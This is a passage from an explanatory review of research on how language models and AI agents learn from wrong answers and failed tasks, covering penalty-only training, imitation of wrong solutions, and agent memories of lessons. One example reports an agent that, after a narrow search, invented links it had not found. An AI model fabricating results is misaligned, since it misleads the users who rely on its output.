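The last column is each old probability multiplied by e raised to the change in its logit, then rescaled. The products are 0.472, 0.359 and 0.106, which add up to 0.937. Dividing each by 0.937 makes them add up to 1.

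The penalty contained no information about which answer was right. Most of the lost probability went to "3" because it was already the more likely alternative. If the right answer had been "5", the same penalty would have raised its probability only from 0.10 to 0.11, and most of the lost probability would have gone to "3", another wrong answer. A right answer that started at 0.001 would have stayed at about 0.001. A penalty can therefore make a right answer more likely when the model already gives it a substantial probability, but it can't supply an answer that the model would practically never give.

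Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* to explain how a model can improve without ever being rewarded for a right answer. Their training runs used a slightly different formula, which divides by the token's earlier probability and so removes the factor p_w from both changes. This penalizes unlikely tokens more heavily, but rival tokens still gain in proportion to their own probabilities.

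A wrong solution may contain hundreds of tokens, and each of them gets the same penalty, including those in steps that were right. Like the child who knows only that 341 can't be the answer, the model gets no information about which step was wrong. The factor 1 − p_w protects some of the correct steps. A token with a probability of 0.99 loses less than 0.01 from its logit, so the penalty hardly affects grammar or routine steps that the model is sure of. It mainly affects places where the model was undecided, and it is reasonable to guess that the mistake was in one of them. But if the model was confident in the mistake, a single penalty barely changes it. People, by contrast, are more likely to correct errors they were confident about, which is called the hypercorrection effect.

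### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition maths problems. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, so it trained on its own current errors, as in SCoRe. One version learned only from penalties for wrong answers and another only from rewards for right ones. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, used both penalties and rewards.

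The researchers measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt, and how often it succeeded at least once in many attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the second measure includes problems the model rarely solves. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in the MATH test set and in AIME 2025, a harder competition.

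| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalties alone raised first-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO's 13.4. With 256 attempts, however, the model scored the same as before training. It had learned to find answers on the first attempt that it could already find with enough attempts. The rise on AIME from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to only two of the competition's 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that the model could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

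Results from Qwen3-4B are clearer evidence that penalties bring out existing ability. The model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, it solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained only the non-thinking mode. Penalties alone raised that mode's score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while rewards alone brought no improvement.

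Accuracy fell noticeably when training with penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps. Adding rewards for right answers, at a tenth of the weight of the penalties, prevented the decline, so some reward may be necessary in long training. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning. A model that knows less would probably gain less, since a penalty can only redistribute probability among answers the model already considers. All the tests were in maths, so the results are evidence of near transfer at most.

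### Why rewards can leave a model with fewer methods

With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained only with rewards solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. This is puzzling at first, because rewards and penalties would change the model identically if the algorithm could take every possible answer into account. The probabilities of all right and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for the wrong ones raises the total for the right ones by the same amount.

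Penalising wrong answers and rewarding right ones have different effects because the algorithm uses only a few answers. Suppose the next word commits the model to one of three methods. It chooses a flawed method with probability 0.6, a sound one with probability 0.3 and another sound one with probability 0.1. Penalising the flawed method changes these probabilities to 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11, as in the table above, so both sound methods become more likely. Rewarding the more common sound method instead changes them to 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. The rarer sound method becomes practically no more likely, although it works just as well.

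Rare methods also seldom appear among the rewarded answers. A method that the model uses 30% of the time has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts, while one that it uses 2% of the time has a 15% chance. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that, in a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the right answers a model already favours are more likely to be reinforced and gain more probability when they are. Training penalises the most common wrong answers most strongly, so the remaining errors become more evenly spread.

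Gai and colleagues therefore give larger rewards for right answers that the model was unlikely to produce. This improved results in maths and number puzzles, both when the model had one attempt and when it had many. Keeping rarer methods might also better prepare a model for problems with an unfamiliar structure, but Gai and colleagues did not test this.

### Comparing wrong answers with right ones

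A penalty doesn't show the model what it should have written. Training on pairs of good and bad answers does, but it makes the effect of the bad answers hard to measure separately. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) isolated that effect by training two copies of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, one to imitate right answers to school science questions and the other to imitate wrong ones. For each option in a new question, they divided the first copy's probability by the second's, then chose the option with the highest ratio.

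One question asks which substance is a compound, and the options include table salt (right) and salt water (wrong). Suppose the first copy gives salt water a probability of 0.30 and table salt 0.25, while the second gives them 0.50 and 0.10. Dividing the first copy's probability by the second's gives 0.6 for salt water and 2.5 for table salt, so the pair chooses table salt, which has the higher ratio. The second copy helps because it is good at identifying tempting mistakes.

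On 1,172 new questions from the same collection, ARC-Challenge, the untrained model scored 60.0%. Training on the right answers to 6,615 questions raised this to 66.3%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came from a single doubling of the number of wrong answers, from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Each doubling of the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The method worked almost as well when the first copy had no extra training.

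Hamdan and Yuret also varied the wrong answers. Near misses taken from the same question's options, such as "salt water", helped most. Wrong answers to other science questions helped less. But even phrases from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about 70%, more than training on right answers alone. Those phrases can't have taught the model any chemistry, so they may have helped because the ratio cancels out whatever makes a phrase probable regardless of the question.

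A few hundred wrong answers also can't contain the facts needed to answer a thousand new questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the knowledge was already in the model, hidden by the probability it gave to other plausible answers. Penalties and contrasts therefore both seem to work by helping a model use knowledge it already has.

The method has two weaknesses as evidence of better judgment. A pair of models can rank someone else's answers but can't easily write its own. The new questions also came from the same collections as the training questions, so the second copy could have learned the typical wording of wrong options in these tests. Hamdan and Yuret found a similar gain on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, but they trained on questions from that test. A better check would be to train the second copy on science questions and test the pair on everyday descriptions.

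### Mistakes without explanations

In 2023, Shengnan An and colleagues had GPT-4 identify and correct the mistakes in other models' solutions, and found that fine-tuning on its output improved reasoning. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025), Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues questioned researchers' earlier assumption that a model needs an explanation of a mistake to learn from it. They placed eight worked examples before each new question instead of changing the model's weights, so whatever the model learned lasted only while the examples were in the prompt.

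In one example, the problem is to find the number of calories in a box of four bags, each holding 20 cookies of 20 calories. The wrong solution multiplies 20 by 20 to get 400 calories per bag, then divides by 4 to get 100. The right solution multiplies the 80 cookies in the box by 20 to get 1,600. Some prompts contained only the right solution, some contained both, and some contained both with an explanation of the error.

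Explaining the mistakes in example solutions made the examples slightly less useful to models, even for correcting errors. Averaged over seven models and four collections of maths problems, accuracy on new problems was 1.6 percentage points higher with unexplained mistakes than with correct solutions alone, and 1.9 points higher than with explained mistakes. When the task was to correct a wrong solution, the corresponding differences were 4.4 and 2.2 points.

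This contrasts with the research on people, in which erroneous examples helped more when lessons explained the errors. One possible reason is that the models could work out the explanations themselves, while a student who can't would still need a teacher. Alazraki and colleagues had the models judge whether solutions were right and explain their verdicts, then had experts rate 300 of the explanations from 0 to 2 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The explanations averaged 0.98 when the prompt included unexplained mistakes, 1.01 when it included explained ones and 0.68 when it included only right solutions.

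Prompts with both solutions were also longer, and the extra length alone might have helped. To make the prompts about equally long, Alazraki and colleagues gave the models 14 right examples instead of eight. Prompts with unexplained mistakes still did better in more than 80% of comparisons across all models, tasks and collections. But at least three of the seven models were better at solving new problems in GSM8K, the school maths collection, when given the extra right examples. The evidence that mistakes help is therefore stronger for judging and correcting solutions than for solving problems. This is also near transfer, because the examples came from the same collection as the problems.

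### Imitating wrong solutions

Fine-tuning usually leaves out wrong solutions. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on them can work better than training on right ones, at least for subjects other than the one used in training. A teacher model, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning for problems from a large maths collection, and software marked each solution right or wrong by checking its final answer against the answer key. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of five student models on about 3,600 right solutions, about 3,600 wrong ones, or both sets together.

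Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same on maths whether it was trained on right solutions (53.51% on average) or wrong ones (53.48%). On three tests of general reasoning, outside the training subject, it averaged 51.44% after training on right solutions and 66.19% after wrong ones. On tests of planning and medicine, it averaged 50.99% after right solutions and 55.40% after wrong ones. Every student model did better on general reasoning after training on wrong solutions.

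| Student model | Before training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.06 | 41.50 | 52.39 | 51.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.49 | 51.44 | 66.19 | 65.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.24 | 65.85 | 75.81 | 76.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.60 | 71.31 | 81.17 | 80.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.10 | 36.72 | 51.07 | 51.49 |

Tian and colleagues note that a solution with a wrong answer may still contain a lot of sound reasoning. In one of their examples, the teacher model had to find a car's average speed over five hours from a graph of distance travelled. It took each square on the vertical axis to represent 40 miles instead of 20. Using that scale, it correctly read off the last point, divided by five hours and checked the total by adding up the stages. It answered 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A student model that imitates this solution is trained on one misreading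 and several steps of sound method.

Tian and colleagues also propose that wrong solutions are more varied than right ones, so a student model can't rely on a few shortcuts. Student models took longer to learn to predict the wrong solutions. After training, they spread their probability over more possible next words as they reasoned, and they wrote "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often. Tian and colleagues interpret this as broader exploration, which helps on unfamiliar problems.

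### Most of the maths "errors" may have been right

Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the 3,660 maths solutions marked wrong into nine categories of error. It classed 2,599 of them, or 71%, as evaluation system errors, meaning that the answer key was wrong or the software misread a right answer. If Gemini sorted them correctly, most of the "wrong" solutions weren't wrong. Gemini may have put some real errors in this category, but it would have to be mistaken very often for real errors to make up most of the set.

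This would explain why both kinds of training improved maths equally. It also makes the general-reasoning result poor evidence that models learn from mistakes, since many of the student models were probably imitating correct solutions that faulty answer keys had marked wrong.

The second half of the experiment allows a rough check of whether genuine errors produced the benefit. Tian and colleagues repeated the training with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where Gemini attributed only 23% of the 8,697 wrong solutions to grading errors. If genuine errors produced the benefit, it should have been larger here, but it was much smaller. Averaged over the five models, training on wrong solutions beat training on right ones by 1.98 points in maths and 1.35 points in planning and medicine, compared with 11.97 points in general reasoning after the maths training. For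 the two largest models, right solutions did slightly better in maths. The two halves also differed in subject and tests, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Imitating maths solutions, whether right or wrong, lowered Llama's score on MMLU, which is negative transfer. The model scored 66.49% before training, 41.95% after imitating right solutions and 62.14% after imitating wrong ones. Training on wrong solutions led to a score 20 points higher than training on right ones only because it did less damage.

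Before any training, Llama scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, another of the general-reasoning tests. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a format the scoring software could read. The same problem seems to affect *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after imitating right maths solutions. Some of the gains outside maths may therefore come from learning to give answers in a readable format. The "wrong" set might even have been better for this, because right answers that software misread and marked wrong are likely to be in unusual formats, and imitating them could make a student model less fixed on one format.

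### Difficulty, length and variety

The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, as errors usually do. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which give the student more text to learn from. Tian and colleagues discarded solutions longer than 8,192 tokens and used equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They do not report matching the two sets by question, difficulty or length, so a difference in any of these could have produced the gain.

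The paper's own results give some reason to doubt that the wrongness of the solutions mattered. Student models trained on both right and wrong solutions did about as well in general reasoning as those trained only on wrong ones. If the right solutions had taught harmful shortcuts, adding them should have reduced the benefit. It seems more likely that the wrong set contained something useful that the right set lacked, although the mixed set was also twice as large.

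Tian and colleagues also developed a training method, GLOW, that ignores whether a solution is right. It measures how much better the student has become at predicting each solution since the previous pass through the data. If the prediction error fell by Δ, the solution's weight in the next pass is

weight = α × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)))

With α = 1 and β = 12, a solution whose error fell by 0.01 gets a weight of 0.47, and one whose error fell by 0.1 gets 0.23, so the method gives more weight to solutions the student is learning slowly. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the mixed set's average from 65.60% to 67.25% in general reasoning and from 52.66% to 55.18% in maths. Early in training, wrong solutions made up as much as 75–80% of those with the highest weights, but their share later approached half. This suggests that the label "wrong" was partly a sign that a solution was hard to learn.

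Slow learning may be useful, but more exploration isn't always better. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared training on solutions from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions learned to predict them more closely but did worse on new problems, because they had picked up a habit of starting one line of reasoning after another without reaching the answer. The result also fits the idea that easy imitation teaches less. Removing the solutions with the most branching improved accuracy by 3.6% on average over five tests. A student that writes "wait" and "maybe" more often could be exploring usefully or making no progress.

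A fairer comparison uses right and wrong solutions to the same problems. Earlier researchers, such as Amrith Setlur and colleagues (2024), proposed using wrong solutions as a contrast to right ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had student models imitate wrong solutions directly. They took one right and one wrong solution to each problem where both were available. One task was Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 3, 5 and 8 with (5 − 3) × 8. A program can check any answer exactly, so there is little doubt about which solutions are wrong.

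| Student model | Accuracy after right solutions | Accuracy after wrong solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34% | 18% |

The students could solve almost none of these puzzles before training, so they did learn from wrong solutions, but only about half as much as from right ones. This is the clearest evidence that a solution is less useful to imitate when it is wrong. It doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, because Chandra and colleagues tested the students on new Countdown puzzles, not on other subjects.

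In competition maths, Chandra and colleagues found that models learned more from another model's solutions than from correct solutions written by people, even when the other model's final answers were wrong. Gemma-2-2B reached 17% with the human solutions and Llama-3.1-8B reached 19%, while both reached 23% with solutions by a larger model. The models also learned more from the human solutions after a model had paraphrased them, so a wrong solution in a familiar style can be more useful than a correct one in an unfamiliar style. But the kind of error matters. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer in which models coped well with many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but badly with even a few errors that spoiled every later step.

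Differences in problem difficulty can easily distort a comparison like the one on GSM8K. The larger model supplied right solutions to 6,913 problems but wrong ones to only 594. Chandra and colleagues randomly chose as many right solutions as there were wrong ones, so most of the right solutions probably came from easier problems.

Hou and colleagues used much larger sets to test whether adding wrong solutions to right ones helps. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate one right solution to each maths problem, which improved its general reasoning less than reinforcement learning did. Training on several right solutions per problem, about 39,000 in total, closed most of the gap, and adding about 98,000 wrong solutions closed the rest. By then the model had imitated as many solutions, right and wrong, as reinforcement learning had used.

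Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions helped because they contained correct intermediate steps. But adding them also made the training set more than three times as large, so the gain may have come from having more solutions, whether or not they were wrong. The researchers identified 138 methods of solving the problems, most of them rare, and found that larger sets covered more of the rare ones. Student models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often outside maths and solved more problems with them. Wrong solutions may be a convenient source of this variety, because developers already have them and normally throw them away.

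## Do the lessons AI agents draw from failures help on new tasks?

Developers can train a model on its wrong answers only if they can change its weights, but an agent can learn with fixed weights by writing a lesson after a failed task and reading it before a later one. The lesson becomes part of the text x that the model responds to, so it changes the probability P(y | x) of every possible answer y.

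### How an agent stores a lesson

The idea of having AI agents write down lessons from their failures goes back to Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent receives feedback, writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Because the agent usually retries the same task, a better result shows that it can correct its earlier attempt, but not that the reflection would help on a new task.

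More recent methods carry lessons over to other tasks. *ReasoningBank* (2025) introduced a memory that works in a cycle:

1. Software compares the description of a new task with those of earlier tasks and gives the agent the lessons from similar ones.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The model reads the record of the attempt, judges for itself whether it succeeded, and writes lessons, each with a title, a short description and some advice.
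4. Software adds these lessons to the memory.

This memory consistently improved performance in the original experiments. But it held lessons from successes as well as failures, so those results don't show what the failures contributed.

### Learning from failures alone

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested agents that had only failures to learn from. They used ten models and three methods, but did not test every combination. ReasoningBank stores separate lessons. SkillOpt edits a single instruction document and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness maintains both general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task.

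The agents worked in four environments: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), customer service (τ²-Bench), copies of real websites (WebArena) and the simulated shop (WebShop). Each agent started with no lessons and attempted tasks that its model had already failed three times. It could see error messages such as "Invalid action!", but nobody told it whether it had completed the task. It learned nothing from successful runs.

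After each update to the lessons, the researchers had the agent retry the tasks it had just failed. They also froze the lessons at intervals and tested the agent on held-out tasks from the same environment, which tests only near transfer. These are some of the held-out results. WebArena figures are percentages of tasks completed, and WebShop figures are average scores out of 100.

| Model and method | Environment | No lessons | Final lessons |
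|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | WebArena, forum | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | WebArena, forum | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | WebArena, shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

On the WebArena sites, the agents repaired between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they had failed, but most did no better on held-out tasks than they had without lessons, or did worse. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired 11.1% of its failed forum tasks, but its held-out score fell. Zhao and colleagues call this the repair–generalisation gap, and it persisted when they extended the household tasks to 800 for three of the models. SkillOpt's held-out scores fluctuated less than the other methods' scores, perhaps because its validation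 step rejected harmful edits.

The similar pattern across many models, methods and environments is stronger evidence than any single row of the table. For example, the forum test had only 27 tasks, which each agent attempted once, so the fall from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks and could be chance.

Some of the repairs may also be due to luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing it three times in a row, which would put the task among those selected. The agent would then have a 10% chance of solving it on the next attempt even without a lesson.

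### Four kinds of faulty lesson

Three annotators checked the lessons from Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol against the records of the failed attempts. They found four kinds of fault, and one update could have several. The table shows the percentage of updates with each fault in the household tasks, and the range across all combinations of model, method and environment that the annotators checked.

| Fault | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | Range |
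|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Treating a harmful step as a success | 41.3 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 19.7–43.8 |
| Blaming the wrong cause | 46.5 | 38.6 | 31.0 | 24.6–53.2 |
| Dropping a condition or overstating certainty | 32.6 | 31.5 | 25.7 | 19.5–35.1 |
| Giving harmful instructions | 35.5 | 36.2 | 23.9 | 23.0–43.2 |

In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent its first 20 steps checking ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there, went on looking for the lamp and ran out of steps. In its lesson, the agent praised the search and advised future agents to check every container of one type before trying another. It credited this habit with finding the statue, although the habit had used up most of its steps.

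On a shopping website, another agent had to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" under office products. It instead opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" under home and kitchen, noticed the different name, and accepted the page as close enough. The lesson it drew was to confirm the current category by checking the page's filters and navigation links, which it had already done. The lesson didn't mention the cause of the failure, which was accepting a similar name.

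The always-go-back rule from WebShop is an example of a dropped condition. The last fault, giving harmful instructions, seemed to do damage in later tasks. After failing to fix a customer's phone, an agent stored the rule that it should transfer a customer to a human colleague if three explanations hadn't helped them find a setting. In a later case, a customer asked which buttons to press. The agent decided to explain step by step, but then recalled the rule and transferred the customer, leaving six required actions undone. In another case, the agent had itself confused the customer by telling them to look in the phone's menus for "run_speed_test", the internal name of a tool. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these cases without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway.

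Assigning blame was harder for these agents than for the child whose subtraction gives an impossible answer, because the agents also had to work out whether they had failed. Even a clear failure can mislead an agent if it was due to chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models a scripted run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson before choosing between the tools.

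Although the fresh session also had an accurate log of how reliable each tool was, it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. This is a mild form of the hot-stove effect.

### Correct lessons were not enough

Faulty lessons explain only part of the gap. In five combinations of model, method and environment, Zhao and colleagues also kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct. This modestly improved repair in all five, but in four the final held-out scores were no higher than with no lessons. The remaining lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task. For example, a correct note that the statue is on shelf 1 would help the agent repair that task but would be useless in another house.

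The researchers then gave Qwen3.5-27B more to learn from. In one condition, it saw the official verdict on each failure, which for some tasks included the action it should have taken. In another, it could return to the failed task for ten more turns to investigate. Both conditions improved held-out scores slightly, and allowing 20 turns instead of ten added little more. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that failures show what went wrong, while successes show how a whole sequence of actions fits together.

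However, the successes came from easier tasks than the failures. Lessons from easier tasks may have suited the held-out tasks better, since the held-out tasks weren't selected for difficulty. A fair comparison would use lessons from successes and failures on the same tasks.

Several other studies have found that lessons from failures do help on new tasks. Their setups differed from that of Zhao and colleagues in at least one of three ways: the agent saw a failed step corrected, something other than the agent located the error, or the agent saw the lesson only when it was needed. No study varied all three separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

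### Seeing the failed step put right

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) drew lessons from both successes and failures on the same tasks. An agent based on GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 requests. Each request required several tools, which the agent first had to find among hundreds with a search function. After every 20 requests, the model reviewed the records and wrote lessons from the steps that had worked, the steps that had failed, or both. The agent always attempted a request before learning from it, so every score comes from a new task.

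| Lessons from | Correct final answers | Required tools found | Average turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 68.1% | 75.2% | 6.1 |
| Failed steps | 71.0% | 81.0% | 6.3 |
| Successful steps | 72.2% | 78.7% | 5.4 |
| Both | 73.2% | 81.1% | 5.5 |

All three kinds of memory significantly improved the answers, with no significant differences among the three. Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it finish in fewer turns. One request was for a fact about the number 42, links to learning materials about diversity, and an example sentence using "excellent". Without lessons, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary and invented the links. With both kinds of lesson, it searched separately for each part and found all three tools.

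The agent probably learned more from its failures here because they were easier to understand. An incorrect tool call immediately returned a failure message, and the agent could keep trying until a call worked. The record often contained both the failed step and its correction, much like Winston's near misses. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the agent often had only a long run that had gone wrong somewhere.

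The lessons also helped with requests on largely different subjects. The researchers froze the lessons learned from one simulated user's requests and gave them to an agent serving another user. Correct answers rose from 72.0% to 75.0%. They reached 78.0% when the agent instead built up lessons from the second user's own requests. This is still near transfer, because both users' requests involved the same search function and the same kind of tool call.

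An agent may also learn from an error it has just corrected, without storing anything. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. They looked at 613 pairs of errors in which the agent recovered from the first before making the second. The agent recovered from the second error 76.0% of the time when both were of the same type, such as typing in the wrong field, compared with 47.5% when the types differed.

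Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. But the same pattern would appear if agents learned nothing and some types of error were easier to recover from. Suppose two types of error are equally common, and agents recover from 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, regardless of earlier recoveries. The comparison includes only pairs in which the agent recovered from the first error, so that error is an easy one in 82% of pairs (0.9/1.1). The second error is therefore usually easy if it is the same type and hard if it is the other type. The recovery rates would be 77% for the same type and 33% for different types, a larger gap than the observed one.

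The 76.0% is therefore only a correlation between recovering once and recovering again. To test whether the first recovery helps with the second, an experiment could start agents from the same later error and either keep the earlier error and its correction in the record or remove them. Even if agents do learn to recover, the same-type pairs show that recovering from an error didn't always stop them from making a similar one.

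### When a program locates the error

An agent doesn't have to work out which step was wrong if a program can check each one. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had models plan routes through mazes one step at a time. The routes often went through walls, even though the instructions gave the locations of the walls. A checking program found the first illegal move in each plan and identified the possible moves from that square. It then added a one-line example to the instructions, stating, for instance, that the only possible moves from square (3, 4) are north and south. In some cases it also corrected the first legal move that led away from the shortest route.

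The researchers collected corrections on 10-by-10 mazes, then tested the model on new problems of that size and on 15-by-15 mazes. The program gave no help during the tests. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the model reached the goal without an illegal move.

| Training problems | 10×10 mazes | 15×15 mazes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 16 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 | 18 |
| 60 | 27 | 31 |
| 120 | 57 | 49 |

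The model could not just look up the answers, because square (3, 4) may have different walls in a larger maze, and some squares in the larger mazes don't exist in the smaller ones. Kumar and Cohen suggest that it learned the kind of constraint that each correction illustrated. This is analogical transfer, since a larger maze requires the same procedure. Corrections from one kind of grid also helped on another if they were about staying inside the grid, but not if they were about a particular layout.

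A further experiment compared the corrections with correct examples from randomly chosen squares, where the model hadn't necessarily made a mistake. When the prompts included a drawing of the maze, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 57% of 10×10 problems with corrections of its first errors and 51% with random examples, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the drawing, it solved 30% with corrections and 8% with random examples, so choosing examples where the model had erred mattered much more.

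The content of the corrections mattered as well as their location. When the researchers randomly corrupted half of the corrections, the success rate with the drawing fell from 55% to 35%. It was also 35% when the program still located the errors but a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections. Few real tasks have a program that can find the first wrong step and supply the right one.

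### Keeping a lesson back until it is needed

A correct lesson can still do harm if the agent reads it at the wrong time. Most memory methods, including ReasoningBank, put lessons in the agent's context at the start of a task and leave them there, so the agent has to judge at every step whether each one applies. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a WebShop agent that had several rules in its context for recovering from poor searches. It found a product that matched the request, but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

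Their system, Sentry, keeps the lessons outside the agent's context and checks the agent's last few steps. If the agent seems stuck or seems to be relying on something it hasn't observed, Sentry shows it up to five lessons from similar failures. Sentry then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovers from the error.

Ji and colleagues collected lessons on 50 tasks, froze them and tested the agent on 50 others. They did this in both WebShop and Mind2Web Replay, which uses recorded web pages. Scores run from 0 to 1.

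| Lessons available to the agent | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, but Sentry still intervenes | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Matching lessons after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| Matching lessons after a failure, and all lessons throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |

The first row is a good control, because the agent still received general advice when it got stuck. The lessons therefore helped on new tasks, but keeping all of them in context throughout cancelled more than half of the benefit in WebShop. The researchers found the same problem in ACE, a method that keeps its lessons in context. Removing ACE's lessons about failures raised its WebShop score from 0.335 to 0.391.

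This could explain part of the repair–generalisation gap. A lesson is likely to apply again when an agent retries the task it failed, but on a new task it may not apply, and then it becomes a distraction. However, Ji and colleagues made these comparisons with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and stronger models may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't apply.

### Turning lessons into small adapters

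Self-Direction stores each lesson as a small set of extra weights instead of putting it in the context. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* for agents based on Qwen3.6-27B. After a failed task, the agent receives only the general reason for the failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps. It then reads the record of its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of how to handle similar situations. For instance, after failing to list a pie's filling ingredients exactly as a recording gave them, it wrote an example about extracting only the dry ingredients from another recipe.

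The agent then trains an adapter on these examples. Part of a language model's work is to multiply a list of numbers, x, by a large table of weights, W. An adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

output = (W + BA)x

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, each contains 80,000. Self-Direction trains B and keeps A fixed. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The values trained in each adapter amount to at most about 0.02% of those in the whole model.

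The agent first attempts a new task without an adapter. If it fails, software loads the adapter from the most similar earlier task and the agent tries again. If the agent fails again, it makes a final attempt without the adapter.

The researchers trained 28 adapters on failed tasks from the easiest level of GAIA, a test of general research tasks, then tried them on 86 tasks from the next level. The number solved rose from 35 (40.7%) to 44 (51.2%). They also tested three adapters from office operations tasks, such as managing scheduled jobs, on 24 workflow tasks, such as tracking progress across meetings. The number solved rose from 18 (75.0%) to 21 (87.5%).

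These scores could not have fallen, because the agent used an adapter only after a checker had rejected its first answer. The agents of Zhao and colleagues had only one attempt at each held-out task, so a bad lesson could make them fail a task they would otherwise have solved. Because Self-Direction gave its agent another attempt, its gains have to be compared with those from simply trying again. On the 86 GAIA tasks, a second attempt without an adapter raised the total solved to 37 (43%), seven fewer than with the adapters. If any of the successes with adapters came on the final attempt, the fair comparison would be with three attempts without adapters, which would probably solve a few more tasks than two.

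The workflow result is weaker because it rests on three recovered tasks out of six. Across all 161 tasks in the same collection, a single attempt solved 64.4% on average, and at least one of three plain attempts solved 73.9%. At that rate, retrying alone would recover one or two of the six.

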